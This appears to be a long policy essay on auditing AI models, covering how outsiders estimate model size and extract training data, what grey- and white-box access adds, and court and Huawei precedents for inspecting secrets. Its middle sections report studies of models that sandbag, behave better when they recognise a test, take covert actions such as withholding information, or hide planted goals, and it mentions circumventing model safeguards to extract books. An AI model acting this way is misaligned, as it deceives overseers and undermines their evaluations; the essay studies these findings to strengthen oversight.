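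Errors in the estimated width carry over into the other estimates. When Ellis and colleagues ran the whole method on models with at least 3 billion weights, the average error was about 40 percent for width, 25 percent for depth and 65 percent for the number of weights. The researchers ran the models themselves, and the largest had 30 billion weights. Customers of a commercial model don't know what chips it runs on, how busy those chips are or whether they serve several requests together, so their timings would be harder to interpret.

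The method is also extremely expensive. Finding the width took between 100 billion and a trillion tokens per model, with a median of about 400 billion. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the median would cost $400,000. It would also take about 10 billion requests, more than 600 times as many as Anthropic attributed to the three distillation campaigns it reported in February, and a developer should notice that many. NightVision shows that the restrictions didn't fully prevent extraction of the width, but they made it far more expensive.

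### Estimating size from speed, price and knowledge

A model's speed gives a cheaper but rougher estimate of its size. To produce a token, the chips normally have to read every active weight from memory. Suppose a group of chips can read 27 trillion bytes a second and a customer measures 135 tokens a second. The chips can read at most 200 billion bytes per token, so the model has at most 200 billion active weights at one byte each. But if the developer uses twice as many chips, or stores each weight in half a byte, the limit doubles. Some developers use a small model to draft several tokens at once, which makes the calculation invalid. Price is no more reliable for estimating size, because it includes a profit margin that only the developer knows.

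Epoch AI has estimated models' sizes from their speed and price. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, notes that such estimates can be wrong by more than a factor of two, and proposes measuring what a model knows instead. A model can reason its way to many answers, but it has to store an obscure fact, such as the year a minor museum opened, in its weights. Larger models can store more of these facts.

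Li wrote 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity with the help of AI and public databases, and used them to test 93 open models of known size. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in weights. Li then used this relationship to estimate the size of closed models from their scores. In the revised version of the paper, the estimate for GPT-5.5 is about 4.7 trillion weights, with a 90 percent range from 1.5 trillion to 15.1 trillion.

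That number should be treated with caution because of its history. Li's first version put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, two researchers found that the code set negative scores to zero, although the paper said it didn't. This raised the scores of small models, which guess wrongly more often. They also found that more than 9 percent of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, but the researchers didn't trust that figure either. Li replied that an AI agent had produced the work in about four days, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

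The revised version is more careful, but small differences in a model's behaviour still have large effects on its estimates. Under Li's fitted line, a model that declined to answer 5 percent of the questions it could have answered correctly would look half its true size. This seems to have happened with Anthropic's Opus models. Without extended reasoning, version 4.6 is estimated to have about 1.3 trillion weights and version 4.8 to have 236 billion. Li attributes the fall to more frequent refusals and doesn't think the model shrank.

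*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) used famous texts instead of obscure facts, assuming that every large developer has trained on *Hamlet* and the Bible. Nikolić gave each model short fragments from 37 such texts and counted how often it supplied the right next word. Larger models did so more often. The test took about 123,000 prompts per model and needed only the text of the answers.

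Nikolić claims only to estimate a model's minimum size. For 16 open mixture-of-experts models, the estimated minimum was never above the true size, but it ranged from 11 percent to 86 percent of it. The estimate for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has a trillion weights, was 111 billion. Among closed models, the estimated minimum was 433 billion for Claude Opus 4.6 and 111 billion for GPT-5.4. Both figures are consistent with Li's ranges, but those ranges are so wide that this is a weak test. The two methods also rank some models differently by size, with Nikolić's curve placing GPT-4.1 well below Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Li's placing it well above.

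A competitor can therefore find out whether a closed model is likely to have tens of billions of weights or trillions without an auditor's help. But the exact number is still secret, and a developer can reasonably ask an auditor who learns it not to publish it.

These methods reveal much less about how a company trained its model. Li did find one clue in models' mistakes. Models that share weights often give the same wrong answer to an obscure question, whereas separately trained models usually give different wrong answers. By this test, each release from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 was a substantial retraining rather than a light adjustment of the one before. Competitors would find this mildly interesting, but it doesn't show what OpenAI did differently each time.

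### Recovering training text

Models memorise some of their training text, and customers can sometimes get them to repeat it. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023), researchers found a prompt that made ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot and produce text resembling ordinary web pages. With $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 passages from its training data, and they estimated that spending more would yield over ten times as many. They told OpenAI about the flaw three months before publishing. The prompt didn't work on the other commercial models they tried.

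The experiment provides limited evidence about trade secrets because the researchers could confirm only passages that were already public. OpenAI had not published its training data, so the researchers compared ChatGPT's output with nine terabytes of text from public datasets and counted a passage only if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched. ChatGPT may also have repeated text that OpenAI had licensed or commissioned, but an outsider would have had trouble telling this from text the model had made up.

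The amount of extracted text was also tiny. If each passage had 1,000 tokens, 10,000 passages would contain 10 million tokens, less than a millionth of the text used to train DeepSeek's V3 model. Nasr and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that many models can repeat about 1 percent of their training data, but only when the researcher supplies the text that comes just before it. A rival who already has that text has little need for the model.

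More recent models can still repeat long works. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 by giving them the opening of a book and asking them to continue. They counted only long passages that closely matched the original. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, their best results were:

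| Model | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

Gemini and Grok complied with the request directly, but the researchers had to get around the safeguards of the other two models. The book is an extreme case. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, and most experiments recovered 10 percent or less. The settings differed between models, so the figures don't show which has memorised the most.

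These results matter more to copyright holders than to competitors. A competitor gains nothing by reconstructing *Harry Potter* from Claude's answers, because anyone can buy the book. But an author who suspects that a developer trained on their book can get strong evidence without seeing the company's records. So even when developers refuse to name their sources, outsiders can already identify some of them.

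### What a tokenizer says about the data

A model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can reveal the broad mixture of languages and code in a developer's data. Many developers build one by starting with single bytes and repeatedly merging the most common neighbouring pair in a sample of text into a new token. Some companies publish the ordered list of merges so that customers can count their tokens before paying for them.

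Hayase and colleagues realised in *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) that the order of the list contains information about the sample. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose the sample contains only English prose and computer code, and a space followed by the letter t makes up 2 percent of neighbouring pairs in English and 0.5 percent in code. Two spaces in a row make up 0.1 percent in English and 3 percent in code. If the tokenizer merged two spaces first, they must have been at least as common overall. With e as the share of English,

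0.1e + 3(1 − e) ≥ 2e + 0.5(1 − e),

so e can be at most 57 percent. Every later merge adds more conditions of this kind, and with thousands of them the possible range becomes narrow.

Hayase and colleagues used this method to estimate that about 60 percent of the data behind GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code, and that 39 percent of the data behind GPT-4o's was in languages other than English. They didn't need to query a model. However, a company may build its tokenizer from a different sample than it uses to train the model, or borrow another company's tokenizer. Meta extended OpenAI's tokenizer to make the one for Llama 3, so many of the entries in its list don't reflect Meta's own data.

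Even a perfect estimate of the data mixture would leave out most of what makes a dataset valuable. It wouldn't show which pages the developer discarded, which ones it repeated, or what it saved for the end of training. None of the experiments on commercial models recovered these choices or the tasks that developers commission for reinforcement learning.

Those tasks may not be entirely safe. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero et al., 2025) reports that open models also repeat material from the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning. Another model trained on the recovered material could regain a meaningful part of the original's performance. The technique depended on controlling the hidden formatting around a prompt, which commercial interfaces usually don't allow, but an auditor who can run a model in any format might be able to use it.

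### What auditors would learn that customers can't

Charnock and colleagues give the recovery of a model's width from log-probabilities as an example of what a grey-box auditor could leak. This could happen, but an auditor who receives log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary would only be able to do what OpenAI's customers could do at the start of 2024. If that were the whole commercial risk, it would be a poor reason to refuse grey-box access. A developer could also tell the auditor the width under a confidentiality agreement.

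The risk grows as the auditor sees further into the model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) ranks access the same way, starting with the model's answers, then adding logits, and then the hidden layers from last to first. Logits can expose only the final matrix, in distorted form. Raw activations and gradients can reveal more, and Carlini and colleagues cite a 2019 result in which gradients were enough to rebuild a small two-layer network almost exactly. Nobody has done this to a commercial language model, and a developer can prevent it by limiting what the auditor's interface returns.

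The table shows what each kind of access would add to what customers can recover. It leaves out documents and conversations with staff.

| Asset | Already recoverable by customers | Newly exposed by grey-box access | Newly exposed by white-box access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Almost none through today's interfaces | A distorted copy of the last layer; parts of others if the auditor receives enough raw activations | All of them if the auditor can copy the files or receives unlimited activations; otherwise only their use |
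| Architecture | Approximate size; width and depth with large errors and at great cost | Exact width | Most of the design |
| Training data | Some memorised passages; a rough mixture if the tokenizer is public | Somewhat better evidence that the model trained on a particular text | More memorised passages, because the auditor can remove refusals and control the format |
| Training recipe | A few clues, such as which releases are closely related | Very little | Some traces, especially if the auditor can compare versions from different stages of training |
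| Infrastructure | Speed, price and guesses based on them | Very little | Perhaps how the developer divides the model among its chips |
| Raw chain of thought | Summaries and imitations, where the developer hides the original | Nothing, unless the developer chooses to show it | All the reasoning in the auditor's own tests |

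## What deeper access adds to an audit

Even a small risk to trade secrets would be a good reason to refuse deeper access if auditors would learn nothing more from it. The case for deeper access rested mostly on argument until recently, but researchers have begun to measure the benefit, usually by planting a fault in a model and counting how often auditors with different levels of access find it. Deeper access often helps, but less reliably than its supporters tend to suggest.

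### The case made in 2024

Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can try every possible input, so an auditor with black-box access has to guess which ones will reveal a fault. Suppose a fault appears on one prompt in 100,000. An auditor who sends 3,000 random prompts has about a 3 percent chance of seeing it, and would need about 300,000 prompts for a 95 percent chance. If the fault appears only after a secret phrase, random prompts will practically never find it.

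White-box access lets the auditor search for misbehaviour systematically. A program can use gradients to find which changes to a prompt would bring the model closer to misbehaving, and improve the prompt step by step. The auditor can also alter the model's activations to see whether any internal state produces the behaviour, or fine-tune the model to bring back an ability that safety training only suppressed. Documents help too, for example by showing which tests the developer has already run.

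Outsiders can get some of these benefits without the developer's help. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running a white-box search on an open model and trying the resulting prompts on the closed ones. But attacks found this way can miss faults specific to a closed model.

White-box access should matter most when an auditor wants to show that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. With black-box access, an auditor can only collect conversations in which the model didn't pander. If the model's activations contained no information about whether a user was liberal or conservative, the auditor could be much more confident that it doesn't. But today's models almost certainly do represent users' politics, and finding that representation doesn't prove that the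 model uses it to flatter anyone.

### How much access is worth in queries

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues compared access with two other resources an auditor might ask for, data and computing power. They measured data by the number of queries, and computing power by the size of the auditor's own detection program, called a probe. The probe was a small neural network that they trained on cases with known answers and tested on new ones.

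They varied all three resources on a grid and trained the probe 64 times at each point. They then drew level curves, each connecting combinations of resources that give an equally good audit. Where a curve slopes, the auditor can make up for less of one resource with more of another, but more access makes no difference where the curve runs parallel to the access axis.

| Task | Models audited | Queries | Parameters in the probe |
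|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detecting swapped answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detecting lies | 4 open-weight language models | 100 to 3,000 per model | 1,200 to 30,000 |

A fairness gap is the difference between two groups in how often a model gives a positive prediction. Deeper access reduced the average error in estimating this gap by only 0.01 to 0.03. Larger probes reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large.

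This is to be expected, because an auditor can estimate the gap from the answers alone. If the auditor sends n queries, half for each group, and subtracts one group's share of yes answers from the other's, the standard error is at most 1/√n. That is 0.1 for 100 queries and 0.01 for 10,000. The auditor doesn't need a neural network either, so the benefit of larger probes may reflect the experiment's setup more than the needs of an audit. With 100 queries, the smallest probes had layers only one neuron wide.

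The task with swapped answers tests whether a developer is cheating, for example by reporting how its model treated a different loan application from the one the auditor submitted. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

With only the model's yes-or-no answer, the probes scored about 0.5, regardless of their size or the number of queries. Averaged over the grid, the logit added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

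The auditor needed more access when the developer cheated more carefully. In the main experiment, the developer replaced the real input with one on which the model was about equally confident. When Goyal and colleagues used substitutes without matching the confidence, the logit alone exposed nearly every swap. This matters for any audit through an interface, because the auditor has to trust that the developer is running the real model on the real input.

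### What the lie detectors learned

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba with between 24 and 72 billion weights. Each model had answered true-or-false questions after an instruction either to be truthful or to deceive. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instruction. These are the average scores for the largest probe:

| What the auditor could see | 100 replies | 3,000 replies |
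|---|---|---|
| The text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| The text and a summary of its log-probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Those and the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Those and five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

In the experiment, reaching a score of 0.86 took 3,000 replies with text alone, somewhat under 1,000 with log-probabilities, and fewer than 100 with a single hidden layer. At this standard, an auditor can make up for less access with more data. No amount of data tried was enough to reach 0.95 without a hidden layer. Reaching it took about 300 replies with one hidden layer and fewer than 180 with all six.

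How many extra replies make up for shallower access also depends on the model. On Mistral's model, 3,000 replies with log-probabilities scored 0.88, while 100 replies with a hidden layer scored 0.85. On Alibaba's Qwen, the log-probabilities again scored 0.88, but the hidden layer scored 0.98. A rule about access based on tests of one model could therefore be wrong for another. Computing power mattered little on any of the models, since a probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035 on average.

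The experiment understates how well an auditor with only text could detect lies. The probe that stood in for this auditor received a compressed count of the words in each reply and had no facts to check it against. But a reply counted as a lie only if it gave the wrong answer, so anyone who looked up the facts would have caught nearly all of them. For example, Meta's Llama, told to deceive, said that Bishkek was a type of Kyrgyz cuisine, which an auditor could doubt without seeing the model's activations.

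Internal access should be more useful for detecting lies that an auditor can't check by looking up facts, and Goyal and colleagues tested some of these too. In one set, a user stated a harmful purpose and asked whether the model knew the answer to a dangerous question, and the model falsely said it didn't. In another, the model deliberately picked a wrong answer. The probes had not been trained on such lies, and with full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on them.

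Deeper access sometimes made the results worse. On deliberately wrong answers, the score for Llama fell from 0.57 with log-probabilities to 0.49 with access to every layer. The probe had probably learned signs of the instruction to lie, which were absent when the model lied for another reason. But on questions about what Qwen knew, full access raised the score from 0.63 to 0.87.

The researchers who collected these lies knew that a model was lying because it had given a different answer to the same question in neutral circumstances. An auditor with only black-box access could also detect the lies this way, unless the model lied consistently.

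Goyal and colleagues are careful about how far their findings apply. Two of the tasks used tiny classifiers that took five numbers as input, and the third used one benchmark and four models much smaller than today's best. The scores are also a lower limit, because an auditor with a better method might achieve more with the same resources. The study is good evidence that the benefit of access varies greatly with the question, but a regulator can't use it to estimate how many queries would replace access to a hidden layer of a frontier model.

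### Searching for planted goals

Auditing games are closer to a real investigation. One group of researchers gives a model a hidden fault, and another group tries to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to aim for high scores from the automated graders used in training, even where the graders were wrong. They then asked four teams to identify this objective.

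Three of the teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden goal. The fourth could only query the model, and it failed. This suggests that deeper access helps, but only one team lacked it. Even if access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team without deeper access.

The game also can't separate the value of access to the weights from the value of access to the data. This matters to a developer because training data can reveal much more of its training recipe than an interface to the weights does. An auditor looking for a planted goal might learn more from searching the training documents than from studying the activations.

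In a larger experiment, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested each set of tools separately. They trained 56 versions of Llama, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

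With ordinary chat alone, the agent was right 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent without using the model's internals. A second AI model wrote varied openings, and the model being audited continued them as raw text, outside the usual conversation format. A similar tool that forced the first words of the model's reply reached 51.6 percent, and one that had the model write the user's next message reached 53.2 percent.

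The white-box tools did worse than these. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on some of the models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, but made almost no difference on models that had learned it from example conversations. One tool, which altered activations to make the model more honest, reduced the agent's overall success rate to 22.3 percent.

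Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools returned useful evidence that the agent failed to use. It sometimes hardly used the tool, and at other times couldn't tell the evidence from noise or turn it into a guess. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have since surpassed, and a better agent might get more from the same activations. For now, the finding weakens the claim that auditors need white-box access to look for hidden behaviours, though it doesn't support giving them only what customers get. Most customers can't make a chat model continue raw text, and letting auditors do so carries some risk to the developer's training data.

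Results from planted faults may also be a poor guide to faults that arise by accident. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted gender or race bias in models for clinical tasks and gave an auditing agent both black-box and white-box tools. How much the white-box tools revealed depended partly on how the training had turned out. Among the models with a gender bias, the tools revealed less about those that kept more of the original model's conversational skill.

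### Models that hide what they can do

A model is sandbagging when it deliberately does badly on a test. This is a problem for an auditor measuring dangerous abilities, because a low score could mean either that the model can't do something or that it won't. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether auditors could tell the difference. The researchers gave a team five models, two of which were sandbagging.

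The team had the weights of all five models, but at first it was not allowed to train them. It spent 160 hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes to look for signs of deception in the activations, and it classified one model correctly. It was more than 90 percent confident that each of the three harmless models was sandbagging, and it recommended one of the two deceptive models as the only one of the five fit for use.

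The probes had correctly flagged that model, but they had also flagged harmless ones, so the team didn't trust them enough to act on the warning. White-box access gave the team the evidence but didn't improve its verdict, much as in the AuditBench experiment.

In a second phase, the team had another 80 hours and could fine-tune the models. It trained them on a single correct answer to a test question to see whether their scores jumped. For the deceptive model it had recommended, the team's estimate of the chance of sandbagging rose from 25 to 96 percent. Even so, it classified only two of the five models correctly, which is worse than chance. It ran out of time to try the method on the task where the other deceptive model was sandbagging. Later analysis showed that training on one example would have raised that model's score by about 35 percentage points.

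Taylor and colleagues found that fine-tuning on one example always restored the sandbagging models' full performance. It sometimes improved harmless models as well, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. But an auditor checking whether a model can help someone build a weapon can measure what it does after fine-tuning, whether or not it was sandbagging before. The method may work less well on a model that sandbags without researchers having trained it to.

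Fine-tuning access is one of the better-supported requests auditors make, and commercially one of the easier ones to grant, since the weights can stay with the developer. Some developers already sell fine-tuning for some of their models. The remaining risk is mostly to security, because an auditor could use fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave better when it suspects it is being tested. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research with AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits of AI, collects evidence that this already happens.

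The clearest experiment comes from Apollo's work with OpenAI on o3, a reasoning model. Researchers edited o3's raw chain of thought and measured how often the model took covert actions, such as withholding information that mattered to its task. When they removed remarks suggesting that the model thought it was being tested, the rate rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. In another comparison, inserting such remarks lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 percent.

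By the first pair of figures, an auditor who left the remarks in place would have seen little more than half of the misconduct, a serious error for a safety test. The experiment required the raw chain of thought and a way to make the model continue from an edited version. Despite Apollo's title, it didn't require activations or weights.

The case for access to activations rests more on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. Citing the system card, the technical report published with the model, Apollo Research reports that Anthropic's probes found unspoken awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5 percent, while the model mentioned such awareness in its text at a rate of only 0.8 percent. If these are shares of all test conversations, an auditor who read only the text of 10,000 conversations would set aside 80 as unreliable and miss another 650 that the probes would flag.

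Nobody has an independent record of a model's test awareness, so the 6.5 percent figure is only as reliable as the probes. A newer Anthropic method, which translates activations into ordinary language, showed signs of unspoken awareness 16 percent of the time. The two figures may come from different tests, but the gap between them is a reason not to rely heavily on either. Another Anthropic experiment provided better evidence. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to test awareness in Mythos Preview and the earlier Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased, so the signals evidently affected what the models did.

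Apollo proposes that outside evaluators should get the same kinds of access as the developer's own evaluators, unless the developer can show that they don't need it or that something else would work as well. Apollo evaluates models itself, so it has an interest in the proposal. It is still a reasonable starting point, because a developer that used activations to check its own model can hardly argue that an outside evaluator would learn nothing from them.

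### Matching the access to the question

Charnock and colleagues define three access levels that are useful for organising such requests. Each level includes everything in the one below. They recommend at least 20 working days for an evaluation at the first two levels and more at the third.

Level 1 combines black-box access with basic information about the model. It gives auditors much that customers don't get, including the raw chain of thought, versions saved during training, a version without safety training and the ability to switch safety filters on or off. Level 2 adds log-probabilities, fine-tuning on the auditor's own examples and the filters' responses to individual prompts. Charnock and colleagues count such fine-tuning as grey-box access, though Casper and colleagues treat it as white-box. Level 3 adds activations, gradients, logits, full internal test reports and detailed information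 about the training data.

They suggest level 1 for minor updates and low-risk models, level 2 for large gains in ability, and level 3 for still larger ones or when a decision to release the model depends on the audit. Developers could apply such a rule easily, but it can ask for too much or too little. Someone checking the most powerful model in the world for a fairness gap needs only its answers, while someone looking for a hidden goal in a modest update may need its training data. Starting from the question, the experiments suggest roughly this:

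| Audit question | Least access likely to answer it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model treat two groups differently on average? | A large number of answers | 1 or less |
| Can it help with a dangerous task? | A version without refusals, with the filters off | 1 |
| Does it behave better when its reasoning mentions a test? | The raw chain of thought, with the ability to edit it | 1, plus editing |
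| Do the safety filters work? | The filters' responses to individual prompts | 2 |
| Is the model hiding an ability? | Fine-tuning on correct examples | 2 |
| Is the developer reporting the model's real answers? | Log-probabilities, or activations if the cheating is careful | 2 or 3 |
| Does the model recognise tests without saying so? | Activations, with the ability to alter them | 3 |
| Does it have a hidden goal? | Raw text prompts, then training data and activations if those fail | 1, then 3 |
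| Does the company monitor every place where the model runs? | Logs, documents and interviews | Mostly outside the levels |

Charnock and colleagues write that different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable", which seems to contradict Goyal and colleagues. They note that backdoors, faults that appear only after a particular trigger, are very hard to find with black-box access, even if the auditor has the whole training dataset. They also accept that deeper access can partly make up for a shorter evaluation. If a model would answer "yes" one time in 1,000, an auditor with log-probabilities can read that probability from a single query, while someone who sees only answers would need thousands. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because more queries can replace deeper access when a fault shows up in ordinary answers but are little help when it stays hidden until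 triggered.

The commercial risk rises unevenly across the levels. Level 1 reveals little to a competitor, apart from the raw chain of thought. Level 2 might expose the model's width, but it requires no more information about training data than level 1. At level 3, the auditor also learns the developer's methods for selecting and filtering data and for generating synthetic data, which are central parts of the training recipe.

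Developers don't have to grant all of level 3 together. Charnock and colleagues say a company can offer different depths of access to the model and to information about it. An auditor testing for unspoken awareness can use activations without learning how the developer chose its training data. An auditor looking for a hidden goal might need to search the training documents. Controlled searches, one of the options Charnock and colleagues list, would show the auditor the passages that match a query but needn't reveal the proportions of the full data mixture.

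### What auditors can usually do without

None of the three levels of access includes a copy of the weights, and none of the experiments on language models required the auditor to keep one. The teams in the sandbagging game had the weights, but they used them to read activations and fine-tune the models, which an interface also allows.

Auditors also have little use for most of the training recipe. Casper and colleagues point out that auditors work faster with the developer's code and settings, because finding good settings for fine-tuning can take weeks or months. But the developer could keep the settings to itself and have its own staff do the fine-tuning the auditor asks for. The record of failed experiments is mostly irrelevant to safety too, except for failed safety methods. For example, the auditor needs to know if the developer tried to train deception out of a model and couldn't.

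Infrastructure designs are the clearest case of a valuable secret that most safety audits don't need. The lists Charnock and colleagues drew up contain no chip designs, data-centre plans or software for running thousands of chips together. An auditor would have learned almost nothing from the files Linwei Ding took from Google about whether a model lies or could help with a cyberattack. An auditor checking how well a company protects its weights needs to see how it stores them and who can access them, but doesn't need the chip designs.

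To judge whether AI is speeding up a company's research, an auditor may need to know how much computing goes to automated experiments. A ratio would often be enough. For example, an auditor could report that automated research used three times as much computing as six months earlier, without publishing the number of chips.

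## Ways to let outsiders inspect secrets, and how they have worked

Auditors can't answer some questions without learning something secret, but the developer can often limit what they see and what they take away. It might let them read a document in a locked room instead of sending them a copy, or run their test itself and give them the score. Refusing access outright is hard to defend if an arrangement like this would protect the secret and still let the auditors do their work. Courts have used such arrangements for decades, and engineers have recently built new ones.

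### Protective orders

Companies that sue each other often need to examine each other's software, even when they are direct competitors. The judge then issues a protective order, and anyone who breaks it risks a fine or other penalty.

The federal court for Northern California, which hears many disputes between technology companies, publishes a model order for highly sensitive cases. Under it, a company puts its source code on a computer with no internet connection in a secured room. The other side's lawyers and outside experts can read the code there, but they can't copy it to another device and can take away only limited portions on paper. The company learns in advance who the experts are and can object to them. Nobody who works for a competitor can serve as an expert. Lawyers who see technical secrets can't help write patents in the same field until two years after the case ends.

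The inspections most like a safety audit come from criminal cases where defendants have questioned software that produced evidence against them. In *State v. Chun*, 20 people charged with drunk driving in New Jersey challenged the Alcotest, a breath-testing device. Its manufacturer, Draeger, refused to show them the source code, so the retired judge who investigated for the state's Supreme Court had to rely on tests with samples of known alcohol content. He found the device reliable. Draeger later joined the case, and the court let two independent firms examine the code. Its order limited the analysis to two versions of the software and to whether they analysed, recorded and reported results reliably.

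The firms found an error in Draeger's device that earlier black-box tests had missed. The device takes a third breath sample only when the first two disagree, and a programming mistake could then make it report the wrong final result. The software also lacked a working check for catastrophic errors. Even so, according to the official summary of the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), the review revealed "few actual errors". The court ruled that the device was generally reliable and told the state to recalculate the affected drivers' results. The code review and the hearings on it took about six months.

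A later New Jersey case concerned the terms of inspection. Prosecutors used TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixed DNA samples, to link Corey Pickett to a murder. His lawyers wanted an expert to check whether its 170,000 lines of code did what its maker, Cybergenetics, claimed. According to the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the company offered to let the expert read the code on an offline computer, under supervision and constant video recording, and take notes only by hand. A breach would bring an automatic $1 million fine. The expert objected that he needed to run the code and to consult specialists in other fields by email. The company's co-founder estimated that just reading the code, at ten lines an hour, would take eight and a half years.

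The defence's proposal kept the terms that best protected Cybergenetics. The expert would work on a stand-alone computer supplied by the company and could have no commercial interest in a competing product, and everything filed in court would stay sealed. The two sides disagreed about tools and liability. In February 2021 the court ruled that Pickett was entitled to the code under a protective order, writing that "Hiding the source code is not the answer." The appeal concerned access, so it didn't settle whether the code contained errors.

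Courts don't always order such inspections. By the time of the Pickett case, Cybergenetics had made trade secret claims in more than ten cases and won every time, according to Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*, although it had sometimes shown its code under a protective order. In *United States v. Lafon Ellis* (2021), a federal judge in the Western District of Pennsylvania ordered the company to produce the code on protected terms after it had refused. New York's highest court later decided that a defendant wasn't entitled to the code, but three of its judges said the question of access under a protective order remained open, according to New York Appellate Digest's *The DNA evidence generated by the TrueAllele Casework System was properly admitted*.

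The Forensic Statistical Tool, a DNA program developed by New York City's medical examiner, did worse under inspection than the Alcotest. A federal judge ordered the office to show its code to the defence, and Nathaniel Adams, the expert Pickett later hired, reviewed it. According to a brief in the Pickett case, he found coding errors and discovered that the program didn't use the methods the office had tested in its validation studies. The New Jersey court wrote that the review had shown the software to be unreliable and that the office had to abandon it. But ProPublica reported that the office had already stopped using the program for new cases in January 2017, and the office defended its earlier results. The court also said that a forced inspection had exposed errors in a competing program, but that program's makers, STRmix (2021), replied that some statements about it in the briefs were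 incorrect.

ProPublica later persuaded the judge to lift the protective order on the Forensic Statistical Tool, and published the code. An AI developer with a product on the market would have a much stronger argument for keeping its code sealed, because the tool belonged to a public office that no longer used it.

### Training data in the copyright cases

Copyright holders have used similar procedures to examine AI training data. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let lawyers for a group of authors inspect its data at its San Francisco office. According to The Hollywood Reporter, the lawyers had to sign confidentiality agreements, leave their phones and computers outside, and work on a machine without internet access. OpenAI could provide another computer for notes, but the lawyers were not allowed to copy the training data into their notes.

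In The New York Times's lawsuit, OpenAI instead set up two virtual machines, which are computers simulated on larger ones, for the newspapers' side to search the data. Lawyers and experts spent more than 150 hours searching in November 2024, but lost much of their work when OpenAI's engineers erased search results from one machine. TechCrunch reported that the newspapers' lawyers didn't believe this was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a change of settings that the newspapers had requested. Keeping everything on the developer's machines protects the data, but inspectors can lose their evidence through someone else's mistake.

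Authors who sued Anthropic gathered evidence that led to public findings before the case was settled in 2025. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup wrote that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. His ruling also disclosed that Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of printed books, which may have interested its competitors. It gave little detail about how Anthropic had filtered the text or mixed it with other data, so much of what makes a dataset valuable stayed secret.

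Public accounts of these inspections describe lost work and disputes over access, but no leaked training data. Courts seal much of the record, so a small leak might not be publicly known. Protective orders sometimes fail. In 2012 a law firm representing Samsung sent its client a report without fully removing the confidential terms of Apple's patent licences, and more than 50 Samsung employees gained access to it. A court later made the firm pay Apple and Nokia over $2 million in costs, but this couldn't undo the disclosure.

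### The Huawei centre in Britain

Britain set up a more lasting arrangement for inspecting the secrets of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. Huawei wanted to sell to British networks, and the government worried that the equipment might help China spy on them or shut them down. In 2010 Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Oxfordshire where British specialists could examine its source code.

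Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who needed high-level British security clearance. A parliamentary committee criticised this arrangement in 2013, and the government then added an oversight board led by a senior official from GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. The board published annual reports. Outside accountants also checked that Huawei's headquarters wasn't interfering with the centre's work.

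The centre produced severe findings even though Huawei paid for it. In its 2019 report, the board said it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks of Huawei's equipment. The specialists had found poor engineering rather than signs of Chinese state interference. One product contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program. Huawei also turned source code into finished software so inconsistently that the specialists couldn't reliably confirm that the equipment contained the code they had read. An AI auditor faces the same difficulty if a developer can show it one version of a model and sell another.

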